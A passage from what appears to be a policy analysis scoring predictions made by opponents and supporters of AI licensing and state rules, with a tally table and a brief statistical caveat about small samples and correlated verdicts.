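| Verdict | Opponents, if licensing means a statute | Opponents, if it means a power to stop releases | Supporters of state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came by the predicted route | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Came by another route | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Partly came | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Has not come | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Cannot be tested | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The totals can't show which side predicts better, because none of the supporters' predictions have been tested. Their three warnings were all about federal bills that have not become law. Opponents have a longer record mainly because some of the measures they opposed took effect.

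Seven tested predictions are also too few to establish the opponents' success rate. If their warnings generally came true by the predicted route a quarter of the time, the chance of seeing none in seven would be 0.75⁷, or about 13 percent. The zero in the table is therefore compatible with a group that is right fairly often. This calculation wrongly treats the predictions as independent. Huddleston made two of the seven, and the verdicts on her permission claim and on Ball's 2026 warning both depend heavily on what the Commerce Department did in a single month.
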